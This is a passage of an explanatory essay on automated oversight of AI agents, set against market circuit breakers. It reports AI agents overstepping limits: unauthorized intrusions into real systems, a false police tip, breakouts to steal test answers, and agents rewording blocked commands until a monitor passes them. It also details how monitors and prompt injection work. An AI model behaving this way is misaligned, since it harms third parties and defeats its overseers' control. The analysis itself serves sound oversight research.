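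Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, argue that a breaker changes prices even on days when it doesn't trip. In their model, investors adjust their holdings continually as news arrives. They can't do this during a halt, so they want to enter it with less stock than they would otherwise hold. As the market nears the trigger, more of them try to sell, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. The lower price makes a halt more likely, which makes still more investors want to sell, so the threshold adds gain to the control loop just where the market is least stable.

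They tested this on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, measuring at each moment how far the market was from the nearest trigger. As the market approached a trigger, prices became more volatile, sharp drops became more likely than sharp rises, and trading increased. Volatility rose most steeply close to the trigger. Some of this pattern might appear without any breaker, because a market that has already fallen 6 percent is usually volatile for other reasons. The steeper rise near the trigger is harder to explain by those other reasons, but the evidence for it comes from the few days when the market came close.

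Other studies of March 2020 disagree about how traders behaved. WFE, the exchanges' international trade group, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is the opposite of a magnet effect, and that selling pressure eased afterward. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares affected stocks with a control group and reports that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening, but that investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. These results can fit with the exchanges' finding of calmer trading later in the day.

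These four halts are a poor test of the magnet effect. On March 9, 12 and 16, overnight futures had already fallen as far as their own rules allowed, so the market opened close to the trigger and left little time for the effect to operate. March 18 was the only day when prices slid for two hours before the halt. China's experience is a better test of what happens when a trigger is close and everyone can anticipate the halt, but it covers two days in a market dominated by individual investors.

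The findings conflict less when the threshold is compared with the market's usual daily movement. By the exchanges' figures, the S&P 500 moved an average of 0.7 percent a day in early February 2020 and 3.3 percent in the first week of March. A 7 percent trigger was ten times the average daily move in the first period and about twice the average in the second. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* quotes Hui Chen as saying that a trigger set too tightly for a market's volatility "could backfire". Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as prices neared the trigger in March 2020, and he thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts.

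Chen would prefer regulators to look for direct evidence of disorder rather than rely on price alone. Such evidence was clear on May 6, 2010, when standing orders to buy E-minis shrank to about 1 percent of their morning level. But traders couldn't calculate in advance what regulators would judge disorderly, as they can with a price trigger. In 2010, many traders told investigators that they were less willing to trade because they didn't know which trades the exchanges would cancel.

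## AI oversight that has already moved to automated monitors

A market circuit breaker compares one number with a threshold. The automated monitors that now oversee AI agents have a harder task, because they must judge whether the user would have wanted a particular action. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Given a request, it issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. In control terms, the agent is the controller, the user's files and accounts are the process, and the request is a loosely worded set point.

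People first oversaw agents by approving commands one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, asked for permission by default before every file change and every command. A developer who wanted a bug fixed might be asked to approve a file edit, then a test run, then a package installation. The developer acted as a monitor who could block each action, but because the agent waited for each answer, nobody could leave a long task running unattended.

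### How people used their power to block

Users approved 93 percent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate proves little by itself, because if 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of them. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, so they did object when a request seemed worth reading.

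Many users had also stopped reviewing some or all commands. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users had written rules that approved certain shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed almost anything, for example by approving any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. An automated monitor was therefore replacing careful review in some sessions and careless review in others, and in many it was adding review where there had been none.

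Anthropic launched auto mode on March 24, 2026, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a set of online notes. On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October, Anthropic began extending that default to most of its other Claude apps on the same plans. Large organizations had to opt in at first, and Anthropic promised to email their administrators before changing the default. Anyone can still switch back to approving commands by hand.

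### How the monitor checks a command

A user or an organization can list commands that Claude Code must never run or must always ask about, and according to Anthropic's documentation, these rules apply before the monitor. Claude Code then allows read-only actions, such as searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which a developer can undo. Everything else goes to the monitor, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. Claude Code also suspends the user's broadest approval rules, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the monitor.

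The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode is a language model. At launch it was Claude Sonnet 4.6, even when the agent used a different model, as Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one, such as "the user already approved this", could lead the monitor to make a bad decision.

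Claude Code also withholds tool outputs, such as the text of files and web pages, from the monitor. Attackers can plant instructions in that text to hijack an agent, a technique called prompt injection. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the monitor receives the resulting command but not the instruction. It can block this because the command would send passwords to an address the user never mentioned.

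Without the agent's explanations and tool results, the monitor can't determine whether the name in a command to delete "job abc123" was looked up or made up. But when Anthropic included them, the monitor did worse on real cases of overreach. It missed the fewest cases when it saw only the commands, though it also blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

The check has two stages. In the first, the model gives a single yes-or-no answer, under instructions to lean toward blocking. Most commands pass and run at once. If the first stage flags a command, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before answering. Claude Code blocks the command only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage let through.

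The model checks the command against more than twenty rules about what to block, then a short list of exceptions, then what the user authorized. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent found matching branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. The monitor should block this because the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

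A separate check scans tool output before the agent reads it. If the output looks like a hijacking attempt, the agent gets a warning with it. To succeed, an attacker has to get past this check and steer the agent into issuing a command that looks harmless to a monitor that never read the planted text.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of getting around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running from a script with nobody to ask, the session ends instead.

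### Error rates in March

Anthropic published the monitor's error rates on three sets of commands.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real commands | Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false alarms from about 850 in 10,000 commands to about 40, but it more than doubled the miss rate on real overreach. That trade is understandable because the first stage alone would wrongly block eight or nine of every 100 commands it checked, and the user would soon be tempted to turn the monitor off. With both stages, a false alarm comes about once in 250 commands.

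The 17 percent miss rate is based on about 9 misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and the monitor may do better or worse on those cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. A user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the monitor would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who had been reviewing every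 action carefully.

### The August study of 1,053 reviewers

Before changing the default, Anthropic tested how carefully people review permission requests. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same dangerous commands to the monitor.

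The testers caught 13.6 percent, and the monitor caught 89 percent. Anthropic also reported that the monitor blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the monitor allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Monitor allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding these reviewers to the monitor would have caught 6 more commands and raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The gain is small partly because they refused only 5 percent of the commands the monitor missed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. If their errors had been independent of the monitor's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. Some dangerous commands probably look ordinary to both people and models.

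Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits the laboratory research on vigilance. But each tester got only one planted dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

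The testers had little reason to care about the outcome, because they worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. The published results also don't include how often the testers or the monitor would have refused harmless commands in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing everything.

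The study compared the monitor with typical clicking, not with careful expert review. It didn't test engineers who know the system and read each command, and they might do far better than 13.6 percent. But a reviewer would have to catch more than six times as many commands as these testers did to match the monitor, so the result probably holds for ordinary users. For high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

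### Tests on real sessions and against attackers

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another model graded the harm.

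Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the monitor by inserting synthetic harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo had designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of how often the monitor misses harmful actions in normal use.

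OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar automatic mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two in a test that ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the automatic check | With the automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

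Most of the gap existed before either monitor acted, although Anthropic presents the result as a win for auto mode. The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, which left their monitor almost nothing to stop. Successful attacks fell by more than two thirds with OpenAI's monitor in place, so on these figures it had the larger visible effect. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

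### What people at three companies still review

Auto mode let people stop both approving agents' actions and watching them work. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three companies on behalf of Anthropic, which presumably chose satisfied customers. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, keeps three or four sessions running at once and checks on them when he needs to. One agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and left three sets of code changes for him to review. Before auto mode existed, he had built his own version, in which a small model approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

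Even these users keep some decisions for themselves. Zhou goes back to manual approval when Claude Code comments on a colleague's work. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health set the monitor not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that the user is ultimately still responsible for what happens, and he checks each command by hand when a session touches production systems.

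These exceptions are sensible because they save a person's attention for a few actions that are hard to undo. However, they depend on users knowing in advance which sessions will be sensitive.

### Incidents during Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic relies on automated monitors for its internal testing too, and in 2026 several incidents went undetected by them or happened where no monitor was working. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to other organizations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

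Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent and found three such incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search missed and that turned up in August, while staff were gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

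People could not have done this by hand. At one minute per transcript, one person working full-time would need more than 75 years to read the 9.2 million alone. But the first search failed because it left out some of the transcripts, and a better reviewer would not have fixed that.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents.

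The best-known case involved a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later, and called the delay "unacceptable".

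Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that most of these cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. When auto mode blocks an agent, it tells the agent to try another way, and the alternative is usually safer. But a persistent agent may keep rewording the same harmful action until one version passes. The limit of three blocks in a row is meant to prevent this.

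Anthropic has built a stricter monitor for its own tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. When a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

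Even a good monitor only works on the traffic that passes through it. Anthropic's classifiers that block help with making biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report in August 2026.

METR reviewed another part of that report, which covered the risk that misaligned models (ones pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic called the risk low. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the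 reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Their reason for agreeing will weaken as models become more capable. The most advanced models are also getting harder to oversee, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

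### What EU law asks of human overseers

While programmers hand approvals to software, the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk, including AI used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. A programming agent isn't high-risk merely because it can run commands, so most Claude Code sessions fall outside the requirement.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two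 people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognize a problem and the power to act on it. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The reviewers in Anthropic's study could refuse any command but stopped few of the dangerous ones, so a company that merely gave someone an approval button would do badly on that measure.

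Gaube and colleagues also distinguish correcting individual outputs in real time from watching a system's behavior over weeks and redesigning it when something is wrong. People can still do the longer-term work after a monitor takes over the real-time corrections, if they have the records and the time.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as machinery.

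## Which lessons from the older cases apply to AI monitors

The delay to the EU's rules gives companies more time to decide which parts of oversight to leave to people. They can learn from the older handovers only where AI agents resemble the engines, aircraft, grids and markets that engineers automated. Six conditions explain much of why some of those handovers went better than others.

| | Engines | Airliners | Power grids | Stock markets | AI agents |
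|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the person too slow or inattentive? | Yes, for fuel control | In some emergencies | In the first seconds, not later | Yes | Yes for routine approvals; unknown for experts |
| Is there a measurable error? | Yes, from exhaust oxygen | Yes, if the sensors are right | Yes, frequency | Only price movement | No |
| Is the monitor independent? | Partly | Partly | Partly; many relays shared settings | Partly; all price bands come from one processor | Partly; agent and monitor are both language models |
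| Is there a safe state? | Low power, in a car | None in flight | None for the whole grid | A trading halt | Often, but stopping undoes nothing |
| Does the watched party adapt? | Engines don't; carmakers did | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Does the fallback get regular use? | At every cold start | In simulators, for a few faults | Some of it | Trading by hand, hardly ever | Rarely |

The closest similarity between AI agents and the older cases is how poorly people did the job. No driver could sense oxygen in the exhaust, and no grid operator could stop a fall in frequency by telephone. Anthropic's August study is evidence that people also handle approvals poorly, but only routine ones, so it gives no reason to stop having experts check changes to production systems.

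The older cases help least with the error signal. On a European grid, 49.8 Hz is 0.2 Hz too low whatever anyone intended. Deleting a shared branch of code is an error only if the user wanted to keep it, and the user may never have said so. Engineers can test a governor against a meter, but they can test an AI monitor only on actions that people have already judged. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor misjudged whether the user had consented.

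Some effects of an agent's actions are easy to count, such as money spent, files deleted or data sent to outside addresses. Like a share price, these numbers measure how much has happened without indicating whether it should have happened.

### Limits borrowed from trading

Phil Venables, who has run information security at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, proposed in May 2026 that companies apply the controls used in electronic trading to AI agents. Trading is a good model because brokers and exchanges already supervise software that acts far too fast for people to approve each action, and they do so without understanding every decision it makes. The blogger meelod's *Useful Is Not Governable* lists some of the checks an order has to pass, including limits on its size, on credit and on the firm's total position. Similar limits for an AI agent might cap its spending, its deletions per hour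 or the outside addresses it can contact.

Knight Capital's losses are the best argument for such limits. They also show how limits fail, because the firm had set one but no software enforced it. An AI agent's spending cap has to block payments before they reach the payment system, not just show the overspending on a dashboard. Limits also need upkeep. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, notes that a 2025 review by Britain's financial regulator still found outdated policies, unclear accountability and too little testing at algorithmic trading firms.

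meelod, who favors learning from finance, also explains where the comparison breaks down. A position limit means the same thing every day, while the right limit for an agent depends on whether it is writing code, answering customers or paying invoices. An agent can also change after a company has approved it, because the vendor updates the model or someone connects a new tool. And some harms, such as a wrong decision about a person's benefits, have no price that could hit a limit.

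Numerical limits work best against harms that grow with repetition. A cap on outgoing messages would stop an agent from sending 10,000 of them, but not from sending a single message containing the company's passwords.

In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) argued that how much assurance a limit gives depends on how well engineers understand the system. If they understand it fully, they can prove that a limit is safe. A self-driving car, for example, can always keep far enough back to stop even if the car ahead brakes as hard as physics allows. A market circuit breaker isn't based on that kind of understanding, and Manheim says it gives "much less assurance".

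Manheim proposes something in between, a dynamic safety envelope. Software monitors for unusual changes, and people adjust the limits as conditions shift. People can work at human speed because they don't approve each action. Manheim's example is a program that bans propaganda accounts and learns from the messages they send. An attacker could feed it misleading messages until it banned innocent people. A detector that detected a sudden change in the accounts' behavior could pause the learning until someone investigated. Manheim calls his proposal a stop-gap and knew of no working example.

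Market history supports his doubts about fixed limits. The first circuit breaker was set in points of the Dow, so it became too tight as the index rose. Price bands that move with the price avoid that problem, but they never stop a fall that is slow enough.

Limits would have the same weakness if software adjusted them to match an agent's recent behavior. If the weekly limit on deletions were always 20 percent above the previous week's total, an agent could delete 20 percent more files each week without ever exceeding it, and its weekly deletions would double in four weeks. It would be safer to let software tighten the limits and require a person to loosen them.

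### Monitors that share a blind spot

Limits on quantity miss harmful actions of ordinary size, so companies also need monitors that judge what an action means. A second monitor may catch what the first one misses, but it helps less if both make the same mistakes.

Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Now suppose that 5 percent of dangerous actions fool every monitor of this kind. Each monitor still misses 10 percent overall, so it misses a share *q* of the remaining actions, where

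0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, which gives *q* ≈ 0.053.

The share that both miss is then

0.05 + 0.95*q*² ≈ 0.053,

or 5.3 percent, more than five times as much as if the misses were unrelated. A third monitor would bring it down only to 5.0 percent. With unrelated misses, three monitors would let through 0.1 percent.

Experiments on language models suggest that this much overlap is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In the example above, the correlation is about 0.47. Hossain and colleagues convert correlation into an effective number of independent judges,

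*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ their average error correlation. By this formula, the three leading models were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

Different AI models can also make the same errors when answering questions or judging answers, though these tasks differ from spotting dangerous commands. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports overlapping errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

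Running the same monitor repeatedly may add even less. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught 8 attacks every time and never caught 20. The other 12 must have been caught between one and nine times each, so the average run caught between 23 and 47 percent of the attacks. If the misses had been random from run to run, at most about 3 attacks would have escaped all ten runs, instead of 20.

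Mixing different kinds of models helps somewhat. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models shared few errors with smaller, openly available ones. Adding five of the smaller models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the smaller models were wrong about a third of the time, so the majority vote's accuracy rose only from 90 to 91.5 percent. The three leading models from different companies did better alone, at 93.3 percent.

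Engineers have often made a check or backup independent by using a different kind of device. A separate chip checks a car's engine computer, and NASA's F-8 had an analog backup for its digital computer. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a simple rule that cuts off its internet access. Such a rule can also fail, as when Anthropic's test environments turned out to be connected to the internet, but the agent can't get an exception by giving a persuasive explanation. This is a good reason to combine a language-model monitor with fixed permissions before adding a second language model.

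### Stopping an agent

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants those permissions to sit outside the model. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) warns that models monitoring other models can become "nested black boxes". He would treat an AI model like a powerful employee who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. He also wants an authorized person to be able to pause or shut down a model at any time, even mid-task.

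A person can use an emergency stop without knowing what has gone wrong, which gives it an advantage over any safeguard designed to detect a particular failure. The older cases support this where stopping was safe, as with the Sperry gyropilot, whose lever returned a ship to manual steering at once. The 737 MAX crews could also stop the automation, but this didn't save them, because they had to recognize an unfamiliar fault while the aircraft kept flying. The pilot of an X-29 couldn't switch off its computers and keep flying.

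A programming agent is more like a market than an aircraft, because pausing it usually only delays its work. But an agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable, and stopping an agent doesn't recall an email it has already sent. An agent that runs a chemical plant is no safer to stop than the plant itself.

An AI system also has no single off switch. Axios points out that advanced systems run across many computers. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a tool that blocks the credentials an agent needs to act, for one request or for a whole company account. In control terms, the tool disables the actuator and leaves the controller running, much as a car's monitor chip cuts power to the throttle motor.

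OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke out of a test environment in 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An AI monitor now alerts OpenAI's staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If the company's own judgment in hindsight is right, 30 minutes would have been quick enough.

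This response would be far too slow for an agent that did damage as fast as Knight's server, which would have built up about $4.4 billion in positions in that time. Bainbridge's advice to match the response to the time available applies here. OpenAI says it is working toward fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

Unlike an engine or a generator, a person or AI agent being monitored may also learn where the threshold is and how to avoid being stopped. Volkswagen wrote software to recognize an emissions test, and Chinese investors sold ahead of a trading halt. An AI agent can reword a blocked command until one version gets past the monitor. If developers train a model to avoid triggering a monitor, they may also teach it to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

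Volkswagen's cars passed the tests the company expected and failed when outsiders measured them on the road, so surprise tests and outside testing seem to be the best defenses. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, according to Axios. Anthropic has fixed some of them. A test like this needs regular repeating because its results go out of date as agents and attackers change.

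### Is human approval only nominal?

Some researchers want people to have more control over AI than an emergency stop provides. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, defend "meaningful human control", a principle that grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons. It requires people to understand a system's decisions, to be able to intervene and to answer for the results. Liu and Xu would let AI handle low-risk work such as data entry alone, have people supervise moderate-risk work, and leave the final decision to a person when the stakes are high, as with surgical robots. Their main reason is that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a decision nobody controls. They concede that the principle has no agreed definition.

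The opposing view is that human approval already exists mostly in name. Manheim argues that if people must approve every decision, the system slows to their pace, which defeats much of the purpose of using AI, and that if it doesn't slow down, they aren't really controlling it. meelod similarly complains that the phrase "human in the loop" covers both a careful expert with the authority to refuse and an exhausted employee clicking "approve" because the queue is too long.

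The measurements support the critics on routine commands. But Claude Code users often rejected the agent's plans, which come up less often and give the user a real choice. The likely explanation is that approval becomes a formality when requests are frequent and almost always harmless, but people can still make useful decisions if a company asks them for fewer.

Liu and Xu's tiers would do this only if the company can tell in advance which actions are high-risk, and that is difficult. Before Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, nobody had thought to prohibit the model from submitting forms, so a person at the top tier would not have seen the tip.

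A company can be held accountable for automated actions that nobody approved individually. Nobody at Knight Capital approved the millions of orders, yet the SEC fined the firm for lacking effective limits. A German court convicted Volkswagen managers and engineers who never approved any individual car's exhaust. Regulators can hold a company responsible for the permissions it gives an agent and the monitors it chooses, as long as there are records of who made those decisions.

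People who only approve work get little practice at doing it, which is a problem when they are also the fallback. A car's computer uses its fallback, a preset fuel mixture, every time the engine starts cold. Ukrainian crews could restore power by hand because they still knew how. After repeated blocks, Claude Code falls back on a user who may have stopped reading commands months ago. This is tolerable for most programming because the agent can wait. If an agent runs something that can't wait, such as a hospital's system for sorting urgent cases, its operators should switch the agent off in drills and time how long staff need to take over safely.

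### What investigation and disclosure contributed

In aviation and finance, many improvements came from investigations. Airbus's tests had missed the 1.2-second gap in the A330's software, and Australian investigators found it by reconstructing the Qantas flight. The inquiry into the 2010 flash crash showed how firms' separate shutoffs had removed buyers from the market. The investigators had detailed records and published what they found. The dispute over Toyota's throttle was never settled without such records.

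Near misses can be as useful as accidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, healthcare and industry collect reports of both, which lets investigators look for patterns as well as study single cases. German engineers fixed the 50.2 Hz threshold before it caused a blackout. The crew who landed the Lion Air 737 safely the evening before it crashed had found the remedy, but the next crew didn't learn of it.

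AI companies have mostly decided for themselves what to disclose and when. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, then told the government through a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its early findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

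State laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents but cover few of them. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will set a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours, with essentially the same definition of an incident. Fischer and Presta say no breakout has clearly met that definition. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet it.

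The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay, though it is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach legally counted as one. OpenAI reported it anyway. The EU's AI Office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

Deadlines that start at discovery can't help with incidents that nobody has noticed. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that Anthropic detected the false Philadelphia tip in late September. The police heard after 81 days, of which more than two months passed before detection and no more than about two weeks after it. Better monitoring would have shortened that delay far more than a stricter deadline. In the Australian case, a deadline for telling those affected would have helped most.

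In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that comes closer to aviation practice. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not outsiders are affected. The guidance also covers near misses, and asks developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause before restarting a system. Hoefer thinks Anthropic had a control incident under this definition when a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website.

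There is still disagreement about who should investigate AI incidents and what they should examine. OpenAI allowed METR to examine the Hugging Face breach, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI recommends requiring one for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that some experts want a new federal agency to investigate. METR wants investigators to find out why an agent acted as it did. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that focusing on the model's behavior could give the company a defense, and proposes examining how managers designed and ran the system. Aviation investigators examine both the machine's behavior and the company's decisions. Sweden's report on the 1993 Gripen crash covered the aircraft's oscillation and Saab's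 decision to accept a known weakness.

Hoefer points out that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as an engineer, which gives companies a reason to write less. In aviation, US law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, though victims can still sue using other evidence. In finance, the SEC can demand a firm's records and then publish its findings along with a fine, as it did with Knight. GovAI recommends testing a safe harbor for AI companies that report early and candidly. If the safe harbor protected the report but not the company, as in aviation, people harmed by an agent could still sue.
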